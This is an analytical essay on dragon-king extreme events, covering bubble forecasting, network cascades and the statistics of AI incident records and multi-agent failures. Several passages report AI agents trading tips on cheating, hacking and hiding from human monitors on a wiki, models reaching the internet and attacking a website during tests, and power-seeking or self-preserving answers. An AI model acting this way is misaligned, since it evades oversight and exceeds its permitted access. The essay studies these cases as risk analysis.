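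Sornette and Osorio explain that having few variables helps prediction because a chaotic system that returns close to an earlier state follows a similar path for a while. Past records can therefore serve as short-term forecasts, though noise and errors in the model limit how long this works. Cavalcante and colleagues conjecture that large networks of oscillators have similar bursts, but they leave open whether anyone can find the unstable states responsible. Machine learning might help where the equations are unknown. *Using reservoir computer to predict and prevent extreme events* (2020) tested a type of neural network, one that learns from recorded data, on several simulated systems, including these two circuits.

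### The log-periodic model of bubbles

Nobody knows the equations of a stock market. Sornette's group instead fits a curve to the price, based on the idea that a bubble feeds on itself. In its standard form, the log-periodic power law model is

ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ).

The left side is the logarithm of the price at time t. The right side has seven numbers to estimate:

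- t_c is the critical time, when the bubble is most likely to end.
- A is the logarithm of the price that the curve reaches at t_c.
- B sets the size of the overall rise and is negative in a bubble, so the price climbs towards A.
- m, between 0 and 1, determines how sharply growth accelerates. If m is 0.5, the underlying growth rate doubles each time the remaining time falls to a quarter.
- C sets the size of the oscillations around this rise.
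- ω determines how quickly the oscillations speed up. Each is shorter than the one before by a factor of e^(2π/ω).
- φ shifts the oscillations earlier or later.

If ω is about 9.1, for example, each oscillation lasts half as long as the previous one, so peaks might occur 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months before t_c. The model is related to the finite-time singularity, but the growth rate becomes infinite at t_c while the price stays finite. Sornette attributes the acceleration to investors imitating one another, and the oscillations to competition between trend followers and investors who trade on their estimate of an asset's true value.

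Sornette stresses that the method predicts the end of a bubble, which may be a plateau or a slow decline rather than a crash. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes false alarms harder to identify, because almost anything except continued acceleration can count as the end of a bubble.

The fit is also less informative than it looks, because a flexible curve with a few oscillations can closely follow prices that wander without any pattern. One way to avoid this problem is to analyze changes in price instead of the price itself. *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* did this for the American market before the crash of October 1987. The oscillations were not statistically significant once the last year of data before the crash was left out.

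Sornette and Johansen replied that leaving out the last year removes the strongest evidence, because that year is closest to the critical time. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it does little to justify using the theory for long-range warnings, since someone forecasting the crash a year ahead would have had only the earlier data.

### The forecasting record

In his 2009 paper, Sornette presents four recent forecasts and counts the first three as successes. The fourth was still open when he wrote.

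| Market | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong | October 2007: bubble ends in early 2008 | A 20% fall about a month after the forecast |
| Crude oil | June 2008: the price is in a bubble | Peak on 3 July 2008 |
| Credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default | February 2009: crash between March and May | A success, by Sornette's account |
| Shanghai Composite index | 10 July 2009: crash most likely on 17–27 July | Peak on 4 August, then a fall of more than a fifth within the month |

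The forecasts identified markets that soon fell, but their timing was less precise. The Hong Kong market fell before the predicted date, and the Shanghai index peaked eight days after the predicted window ended. The Shanghai miss alone is weak evidence against the forecasting method, because the window was meant to be right only 60% of the time.

Sornette also cites a forecast he and Johansen made in January 1999 that Japan's Nikkei index would rise by 50% that year, when other forecasters expected it to keep falling. He puts the actual rise at more than 49%, although the index gained only about 37% between the end of 1998 and the end of 1999. The direction was right, but the forecast was of a recovery, so it provides little evidence that crashes can be predicted. His 2025 essay also cites warnings before the 2006 peak in American house prices and before major falls in Chinese stocks. The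 housing warning is one of the better examples because the group posted the paper containing it publicly in June 2005, well before the peak.

As with outlier tests, a list of successful forecasts is hard to judge without the number of attempts. Suppose a market that has risen steeply has a one in three chance of peaking within any given forecast window, so that a forecaster with no skill is right a third of the time. That forecaster has about a 4% chance of getting three forecasts out of three right, but a 70% chance of getting at least three right out of ten.

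Sornette's group began the Financial Bubble Experiment in November 2009 to deal with this problem. The group published a digital fingerprint of a file of forecasts and released the file itself months later. Anyone could then check that the file matched the fingerprint, so the group could not change its forecasts or drop the failures. Keeping the file secret until its release also prevented the forecasts from influencing the market.

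Sealing a forecast fixes the prediction but not the criteria for success. A fair test would also set those criteria in advance and compare the chosen assets with others that had risen just as fast but did not show the log-periodic pattern. If both groups peaked equally often, the pattern would predict peaks no better than a steep rise alone. The evidence for the model still comes largely from Sornette's own account of its successes, which is not enough to show that it can forecast crashes.

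More recently, Sornette has put less emphasis on predicting dates. His 2025 essay compares prediction to the work of a doctor, who recognizes the conditions for illness without knowing the day it will begin. The 2026 essay extends this approach to geopolitical crises. It proposes measuring how much news activity is a reaction to earlier news, and ranking sources by how much further activity they trigger.

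The 2026 essay argues that such monitoring works, citing reports that Chinese analysts used AI and public data to track American military operations in Iran. But detecting an army's preparations is different from detecting an instability that nobody planned. A diagnosis without a date is also harder to test. It would need to give the probability of a crisis within a stated period, so that others could check whether crises follow about 30% of the warnings that give a 30% chance.

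### Forecasts of rupture

The same mathematics has a more convincing application in engineering. Sornette describes tests of rocket pressure tanks made of layered carbon composites, in which engineers steadily increase the load and record the sound energy that cracks release. The energy rises in accelerating bursts that the log-periodic model fits well. According to Sornette, the European aerospace industry routinely uses the method to judge the reliability of such structures.

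Pressure tanks suit the method better than markets do. The sound comes directly from the damage, the damage does not heal, and the engineers control the load. They can test many tanks of the same design and soon learn whether each forecast was right. Tanks also don't react to forecasts the way investors do, who may sell if they believe a crash is coming and so bring it forward. The method's routine use is better evidence than a close fit made after a tank has failed, which would prove as little as it does for markets. However, the evidence of routine use also comes from Sornette's account.

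### Preventing cascades in networks

Prevention does not always require a forecast of when the event will happen. Lin, Burghardt and colleagues (2018), in *Self-organization of dragon king failures*, simulated a network loosely based on a power grid, in which each part is connected to three others and is either weak or strong. A weak part fails as soon as one neighbour fails, and a strong part fails when two do. Each step of the simulation works as follows:

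1. Pick a part at random. If it is strong, it wears out and becomes weak, and the step ends. If it is already weak, it fails.
2. Let the failure spread until it stops.
3. Repair every failed part. Each weak part that failed has a small probability of becoming strong.

This copies the common practice of spending money where something has just broken. The network settles into a state in which most failures are small and roughly follow a power law, but occasionally more than 99.9% of the parts fail at once. In a comparison version where strong parts never fail, a failure stays within one cluster of connected weak parts, and these near-total collapses do not occur.

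The collapses begin when a failing cluster of weak parts is large enough to have two links to the same strong part. That part then fails and can spread the failure to another weak cluster. The same mathematics explains the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. In a network with 100 times as many parts, the initial cluster therefore has to be only 10 times as large for the failure to reach a second cluster. A near-total collapse requires a larger initial cluster, but in the simulations its size also grows more slowly than the network, increasing about 15-fold when the network grows 100-fold.

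Making the network larger therefore does little to prevent collapses. When strengthening is very rare, a network ten million times as large collapses only about ten times less often. Lin and colleagues also warn that, because collapses are rare, someone who observes the system only briefly may conclude that it is safe.

The timing of collapses in the model is hard to predict, because the time since the last one is almost no help and the overall share of weak parts is usually a poor guide. But the size of the first cluster to fail predicts very accurately whether a collapse will follow. An operator can measure that size before anything fails, by tracing the weak parts connected to a given one, and so identify where a collapse could start.

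Lin and colleagues used this to prevent collapses. They picked a few weak parts at random, found the cluster each belonged to, and strengthened one part of the largest cluster. The overall rate of strengthening stayed about the same. Comparing three to seven clusters at a time made collapses orders of magnitude rarer and reduced other large failures too.

Strengthening a single part picked at random, without comparing clusters, made collapses more common than the original practice did. When a large cluster fails, the original practice gives every part in it a chance of becoming strong, so most of the strengthening goes to large clusters, an advantage that random picking loses. Lin and colleagues recommend upgrading vulnerable parts before they fail, or strengthening failed parts slightly more often. Their model is idealized, with failures always spreading when the rules allow it, so these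 are untested suggestions for real grids.

Another way to prevent dragon kings is to change how stress builds up and is released. In *Dragon kings in self-organized criticality systems*, Mikaberidze, Plaud and D'Souza (2023) studied models similar to Bak's sandpile, the standard examples of systems without dragon kings. They found that dragon kings appear even in these models if stress arrives in steps that are too large compared with the rate at which cascades release it.

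In these models, the system can stay quiet for a while after passing its critical point, because not every disturbance starts a large cascade. Meanwhile, each step adds to the surplus stress. Once a large cascade starts, it continues until it has released the whole surplus, so its size is the surplus divided by the amount each failure releases. If each failure releases more, small cascades are enough to return the system to its critical point, and no large surplus builds up.

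In simple networks, the step size above which dragon kings appear is proportional to the release rate to the power 2/3. If the release rate falls by a factor of 1,000, the steps must be 100 times smaller to avoid them. Simulations on networks of 5,000 parts agreed with this rule. Mikaberidze and colleagues conclude that operators should add stress more smoothly or release more of it during small cascades.

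In their model, an observer who knows the total stress can calculate the chance that the next disturbance will start a dragon king. If only the failures are visible, the observer has no warning until they begin to grow exponentially, after the cascade has started. Research on small patterns of connections may offer earlier clues. *Power Grids to Epidemics* (Galoustian, 2026) reports a finding that certain patterns can trigger major cascades, which could help predict sudden shifts.

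A warning can prevent a disaster only if someone acts on it. Sornette's 2025 essay describes his study with Dmitry Chernov of more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters, in which organizations had suppressed signs of danger. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had data showing that damage to its seals increased sharply at lower temperatures, but managers launched it at 2 °C. People could therefore have prevented some disasters with information they already had, but a study of disasters alone cannot measure how reliable such warnings are, because it leaves out the times when similar warnings came and no disaster followed.

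## What records of AI incidents can say about AI catastrophes

To test AI failures for dragon kings, an analyst would need a consistently counted list of incidents, with the severity of each measured in units such as deaths or dollars. Existing records provide neither. Even an ideal list would leave most of the question unanswered, because an analyst can estimate the slope of the tail from small incidents but can learn very little from them about a separate class of enormous ones.

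### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of events in which an AI system reportedly contributed to harm or near harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as a specific event or traceable episode, so ten news reports about one event count as one incident. The threshold for harm is low enough that an unjustified account suspension can qualify, though routine downtime normally does not.

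According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses language models to automatically sort clusters of news articles into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The monitor is likely to treat articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event, so it may count a long-running story several times. The OECD gives two different figures for the average number of incidents and hazards identified per day, around 10 and around 30. The monitor also includes a four-hour fault that caused only inconvenience, listed as *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026), which the AI Incident Database would normally exclude.

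*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged duplicates across these two records and a third, AIAAIC, and counted 1,901 incidents. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 incidents. The gap shows how much the sample size depends on the counting rule. It doesn't measure error, because the two projects used different sources and definitions.

AI agents make counting incidents even harder. Fortune (2026) describes findings by independent researchers that OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. In more than 15,000 edits, the agents shared tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. These edits could count as one incident or thousands. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to record a campaign as one incident and to add separate records only for parts that are useful on their own. This is sensible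 for an archive, but it makes the size of the largest event depend partly on editorial judgement, much as the size of a market crash depends on whether analysts add up its daily falls.

### Severity without units

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) divides actual harm into three classes (incidents, serious incidents and disasters) and does not assign a number to each event. A language model fills in the monitor's "Severity" field, but for the entry *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), that field contains only "AI hazard".

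The MIT AI Incident Tracker comes closer to a scale by rating incidents in the AI Incident Database from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzed 1,498 of these incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 were rated 1 and 10 were rated 5. The paper treats the ratings only as ranks, because the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5.

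Ranks are not enough to estimate α. About one incident in 150 reaches level 5. If level 5 begins at 100 times the loss where the tail starts, a power law through these two points has an α of 1.09. α is 0.73 if level 5 begins at 1,000 times that loss, and 0.54 if it begins at 10,000 times. The same ratings are therefore compatible with a finite or an infinite mean loss. The top level also has no upper limit, so a loss of $10 billion and one of $10 trillion could both be rated 5, and the ratings would not distinguish a dragon king from other level 5 incidents.

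Other records have similar limits. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rates 96% of autonomous-vehicle incidents between 2014 and 2025 as negligible or minor, and only three as substantial. It finds a weak upward trend in weighted severity (p = 0.078), but the trend depends partly on the weights chosen for each severity level. It recommends standard severity scales, such as those used for road injuries. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores agents on how far they knowingly exceeded their task and how much they deceived people. These scores measure conduct, so an agent can score high while doing little damage.

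In September 2026, Anthropic described the severity of several incidents in words, saying that its models had kept to the exercises they were given, had acted as single instances and had not concealed evidence. These descriptions help explain how the incidents arose, but researchers would need numerical severities to fit the tail of a distribution.

### The missing tail fit

A search of preprints found no published tail fit for the harm done by AI incidents. *RiskNet* fits a power law with an exponent of about 2.53 to the number of news reports per incident, but this measures attention, which may have little to do with harm. It is unclear whether the exponent refers to the density, which would make α about 1.53, or to the exceedance probability, which would make α about 2.53.

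*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) measured the severity of individual wrong answers by putting 10,000 questions to each of 21 language models and scoring the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a truncated power law for four, an exponential for four and a pure power law for none. Because the scale stops at 4, these results cannot show what happens in an unlimited tail. They also depended on how fine the scale was. When Wang merged its nine levels into five, the new ranking of models by tail slope had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original.

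### How reporting distorts the slope

Better severity scales would not make up for missing incidents. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They warn researchers that a lack of records is not evidence that no incidents occurred.

Suppose the chance that an incident enters the record rises with its size to the power γ. If the true tail exponent is α, the recorded exponent is α − γ. For example, if the record captures 10% of losses of $1 million and all losses above $100 million, γ is 0.5 in between, and a true α of 1.2 looks like 0.7. An analyst who extends that slope will expect a tenfold larger loss to be 5 times rarer, when it is actually 16 times rarer. Because the tail looks too heavy, a real dragon king may pass as ordinary. If a record instead includes many trivial faults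 or splits long episodes into pieces, the slope becomes too steep, and an ordinary large incident can look like a dragon king.

Developers' own disclosures have a different bias. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had not disclosed the wiki episode because it resembled incidents it had already shared. Leaving out repeats makes the disclosures useless for estimating how often incidents happen, though it may be reasonable when the purpose is to describe new kinds of behaviour.

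The number of recorded incidents also depends on how hard a company looks. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four cases of models reaching the open internet during tests. All four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, and a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. They are therefore closer to one event with a common cause than to the independent draws that a tail fit assumes. One model attacked a company's website in four separate runs, which again could be counted as one incident or four.

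### A mixture of ordinary incidents and dragon kings

Now suppose that someone solved all these problems and had a complete list of incidents with exact losses. Let π be the share of incidents that are dragon kings, and let H(x) be the probability that a dragon king is larger than x. The exceedance probability for all incidents above the threshold u is

P(X > x) = (1 − π)(x/u)^(-α) + πH(x).

The small incidents determine the power-law exponent α quite well, but they contain almost no information about π, the probability that an incident is a dragon king. If one incident in 1,000 were a dragon king, a list of 1,000 incidents would have a 37% chance of containing none. The small incidents contain even less information about H, which describes how large dragon kings are, because a list without a dragon king has no data on their size.

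A longer list does lower the upper bound on π, but not the bound on how often dragon kings happen. If they occur independently at a constant yearly rate r, the probability of none in T years is exp(−rT). This equals 5% when rT is ln 20, or about 3. With no dragon king in T years, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is therefore

r < 3/T.

Four years without a catastrophe, about the time since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, are consistent with a rate of up to 0.75 catastrophes a year. The number of small incidents doesn't change this bound. With 1,000 incidents in four years, the bound on π is about 0.3%, and 0.3% of 250 incidents a year is 0.75. With 10,000 incidents, the bound on π is ten times lower, but there are ten times as many incidents a year, so the result is the same.

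This bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it, since four quiet years are also compatible with a rate of zero. Lowering the bound to 1% a year by waiting would take 300 quiet years.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for a technology that changes as fast as AI. The table shows how the bound on the current rate depends on this assumption.

| Rate during four quiet years | 95% upper bound on the current yearly rate |
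|---|---|
| Halved each year | 0.2 |
| Constant | 0.75 |
| Doubled each year | 1.6 |
| Zero until the last year, when the mechanism first became possible | 3 |

The uncertainty about the annual cost of dragon kings can easily exceed the total cost of all other incidents. If 250 incidents a year cost more than $1 million each, and their costs follow a power law with α = 1.2, their mean cost is $6 million and their total is $1.5 billion a year. Dragon kings costing $100 billion each would add an average of $1 billion a year if they occurred once a century, but $75 billion a year if they occurred 0.75 times a year, a rate consistent with the record.

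Analysts might learn more from small incidents by looking beyond their sizes. For example, an account of a near miss can show that an amplifier exists, even if it did no damage that time. Sizes alone may give no sign of the danger, as with the small cascades in the branching model.

### Forecasts of rare model behaviours

Researchers have tested extrapolation directly in one area of AI safety. Developers try out a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and users then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to forecast whether behaviour that never appeared in the small test would appear in the larger sample.

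A model's answers to the same query vary, so even a query it almost always refuses has some small probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues measure p for every test query and convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ increases. This is the exponential tail (ξ = 0) of the threshold theorem. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

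In practice, if p is the probability that the riskiest query produces the behaviour, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in 10^6 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 once in 10^4. The exponent, which is proportional to −ln p, has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling at that rate, it will be 2.7 for 10,000 queries, or about once in 460 attempts, and 1.8 for 100,000 queries, or about once in 60.

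Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some misses were very large. A log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

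They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, but it was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the unwanted answer more likely than not.

These are good results for extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, and they show that rare failures of AI systems can be predictable. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could fail, since attackers may adapt and people may use models in new settings. A new mechanism would also break it. The method treats each query separately, so it cannot capture one failure causing another. It also forecasts only how often a behaviour occurs, not how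 much harm follows.

Wang's study shows that extrapolation can fail even without a new mechanism. Wang used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for only four. On average, the slope of the tail was nearly the same for easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity.

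### Tails that bend down

A tail can also fall faster than a power law beyond the data. Grilo (2024) argues this in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, using deaths in conflicts between 1400 and 2000, measured each year as a share of the world population. A power law fitted to the deadlier half of the years implies about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per year. One fitted to only the 32 deadliest years implies about 1 in 100 billion. The estimates differ because the tail becomes much steeper once annual deaths exceed about 0.1% of the population.

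Grilo considers dragon kings and argues that a power law remains a reasonable starting point, because the unobserved part of the tail might be flatter than a power law but might equally be steeper. Grilo concludes that believing a conflict involving AI has a decent chance of causing extinction would require extraordinary evidence.

The evidence for the bend is weaker than one would expect from 601 years of data. The deadliest years come from the first half of the 17th century, mainly because of the Thirty Years' War, so many of the 32 points may belong to a single conflict. That ranking also depends on a correction for unrecorded deaths, which multiplies the figures for that period by about 12. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, supplied the correction and described it as little better than a guess. Without it, the deadliest years fall in the two world wars. Counting by year also splits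 up long wars, so a war that killed 10% of humanity over ten years would appear as ten years of 1%. Grilo attributes the bend to the limit that population places on deaths, but the bend begins at one-thousandth of that limit.

Grilo is right that ignorance about π is not evidence that π is large. But if the flatter and steeper fits are equally likely to be correct, the chance of extinction is the average of 0.01% and 1 in 100 billion, or about 0.005%. Giving the steeper fit equal weight only halves the flatter fit's estimate, however small the steeper fit's own figure is. Unless there is strong evidence against the flatter tail, it accounts for most of the estimated risk.

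### Scenarios instead of extrapolation

If the data cannot determine π and H, analysts can try to estimate them by working out how a catastrophe might happen. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that for advanced AI, nobody can even list all the events that need a probability. They call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem.

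Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats. Each round adds some events that no one had imagined before. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the two teams independent, which should make it harder for the scenario writers to persuade themselves that a vivid story is likely.

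An existing exercise shows the level of detail they want. In 2024 the US terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses on property, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The programme specified the amount of caesium, the weight of explosive and the wind.

Insurers know which buildings and workers they cover in the area, so they can estimate the loss from such an attack with some confidence, but they have no comparable data on its probability. Scenarios therefore help more with H than with π. Adding detail to a scenario makes the loss easier to estimate but the event less likely, since each detail is another condition that has to hold. A set of scenarios also leaves out events nobody has imagined, so its total probability may be too low even if every individual estimate is right.

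Incident records can help with the steps of a catastrophe scenario that have already happened, such as an agent reaching the internet by mistake or agents exchanging advice on how to avoid monitors. If analysts also know how many times such a step could have occurred, as with Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, they can estimate how often it does. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps gives the probability of the whole scenario only if the steps are independent, and shared models or feedback between systems could make several steps occur together.

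## Whether AI failures could be amplified in the same ways

Researchers cannot tell from incident records how likely a separate class of enormous AI failures is, but they can look directly for mechanisms that would amplify failures. As in a geological fault or a market, such a mechanism must be weak in ordinary incidents and strong in a few. Experiments have measured parts of several candidate mechanisms in language models, but they measured wrong answers, matching choices or agreement, and extending those results to large-scale harm is still reasoning by analogy.

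### One flaw in many places at once

AI systems could fail at the same time without influencing each other if many products run the same model. Suppose 10,000 businesses use language models for the same task, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error on a given day. The average is 10 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 3. If all the businesses rely on one model that fails for everyone at once, there are 10,000 errors on about one day in 1,000 and none on the other days.

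More generally, if n users each have an error probability q, and the correlation between any two users' errors is ρ, the variance of the count is

nq(1 − q)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation in this example from 3 to 32. The average stays at 10, so sharing a model concentrates the same average harm in fewer, larger events.

Using models from different companies should reduce the correlation, but perhaps by less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same answer on questions both got wrong.

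| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer and sharing an underlying architecture each raised agreement between models by 7 or 8 percentage points. On both leaderboards, more accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. The most accurate models may therefore make the most similar errors.

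Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who take the same exam would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. Even if models make the same mistakes, they fail simultaneously only when something presents the same problem to all of them at once.

Kim and colleagues tested how correlated judgements could affect hiring by having 20 models rate real résumés against job descriptions. In their simulated market, every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm uses the same model, they all choose the same quarter, and 75% get none. However, when each firm could hire only one person, the applicants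 who found jobs got ones they preferred more when all firms shared a model than when firms used different ones. The harm from correlated judgements therefore depends on how the rest of the system adjusts.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared an error shared by a whole team of agents with one that has to spread from a single agent. They gave the teams questions that require combining facts from several documents, and organized the teams in six ways, including a chain, a debate and a vote. False information in the input that all the agents shared lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while false information given to only one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate to begin with, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points under the shared error.

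Part of the difference arises because a shared input misleads more agents at the start. Even so, the small loss from a single misled agent suggests that a common cause is more dangerous than contagion in teams like these.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known precedent for a simultaneous failure comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to computers running its protection program. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in the system for checking updates let faulty data through. Loading the data made the program try to read memory outside the permitted range, which crashed Windows. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected.

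Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet it grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and cut people off from healthcare and banking services (Insurance Journal, 2024). Microsoft attributes the broad impact to the number of critical services that CrowdStrike's customers run. The number of failed devices would therefore be a poor measure of severity.

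The computers' failures were linked only through their supplier. In terms of the branching model, each failure triggered no others, so analysts who look only for contagion would miss this kind of risk.

The outage also shows the limits of a rollback. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected every computer that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

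Releasing an update in stages limits the damage before anyone has to react. CrowdStrike already did this for new versions of its main program, but not for the rapid updates that caused the outage. It promised to start staging those too. If the update had gone first to 1% of the affected computers, and engineers had noticed the crashes before the next stage, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

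It is less clear whether the outage was a dragon king. These updates were normally released simultaneously, so the amplifier was present every time and only the fault was new. To classify the outage, an analyst would need to know the sizes of other failures caused by faulty updates.

An AI company that moves all its users to a new model at once takes a similar risk. A crashed computer is obvious within minutes, but a model could write subtly insecure code for months before anyone noticed. Releasing the model in stages helps only if the flaw becomes visible during the early stages.

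### Agreement among agents

AI agents can also be coupled directly, by responding to each other. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether groups of agents reach agreement without being told to. The groups usually consisted of 24 copies of one language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents remembered only their last five interactions, and their instructions did not mention a wider group.

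With each of the four models tested, the whole group settled on a single letter. This happened within about 15 rounds for three of the models, and groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The groups had preferences that single agents lacked. When copies of one model could choose only Q or M, they chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is indistinguishable from chance. By the third turn, when they could remember two results, they chose M 56% of the time, and the groups tended to end up with M. Safety tests on one agent at a time would miss this kind of bias.

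Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose the other letter. The share of the group these agents had to make up to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In one model, groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any such agents.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured the strength of the coupling itself. Their agents chose between two meaningless options, one agent at a time, after seeing what all the others currently favoured. Let m be the share favouring the first option minus the share favouring the second. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

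P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

The number β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0, the agents choose at random. The group is in balance when m = tanh(βm). If β is 1 or less, the only solution is m = 0, an even split. Above 1, a majority forms, and m is 0.50 at β = 1.1, 0.86 at β = 1.5 and 0.96 at β = 2. The change at β = 1 is a phase transition, and the same equation describes a simple model of a magnet.

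Unanimity requires a stronger force. When everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(-2β), so a group of n agents has about n × e^(-2β) dissenters at any given time. This number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of n, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, the majority force also weakens as the group grows, so each has a critical group size beyond which unanimity becomes practically impossible. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. The critical size rose steeply with a model's score on a test of general knowledge. If that trend has continued, today's models can coordinate in much larger groups, but the trend is based on a small number of models from 2024 and earlier.

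Groups of AI agents often fail to coordinate on harder tasks. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with and to vote on when to stop. Even without disruptive agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. Most failed groups ran out of time. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67% of runs and the smaller in 16%, which fits the link between ability and coordination.

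These results do not show that agents would coordinate on anything harmful. The letters and options had no consequences, the agents in each group were copies of one model, and Ashery and colleagues rewarded matching. A group that always agrees is permanently synchronized, and dragon kings occur in a different part of Sornette's phase diagram.

The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) gives flash crashes in stock trading as an example of unwanted synchronization among AI agents. But the Flash Crash of 2010 happened before modern language models existed, so it is only an analogy for their behaviour. The OpenAI agents that exchanged advice on a German wiki are more direct evidence, since they had a shared channel outside any laboratory game, but the number of posts does not show how many agents acted differently because of them. For agreement to cause large-scale harm, the agents would also need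 access to something valuable and the ability to act on it before anyone intervened.

### Errors that spread from agent to agent

A few experiments come close to measuring a branching ratio for AI errors. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) gave a false claim to one of six copies of Grok 4.3 and counted how many of the others adopted it. They varied how many other copies each copy could communicate with.

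| Links per agent | Agents convinced directly by the first | Share of the other five convinced in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

The middle column is an estimate of the branching ratio, and it passes 1 somewhere between two and four links. Yet no runaway cascade followed. With five links, the first agent reached everyone directly and convinced a third of them, and a third was also the final share, so later rounds added little or nothing. (The last column comes from 12 of the 36 tasks, so the comparison is approximate.)

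Exactly one third of the agents exposed to the claim adopted it, however many links there were. That could happen if the agents, which are all copies of the same model, all accepted the claim on a third of the tasks and all rejected it on the rest. The branching ratio would then mostly reflect a shared weakness instead of contagion.

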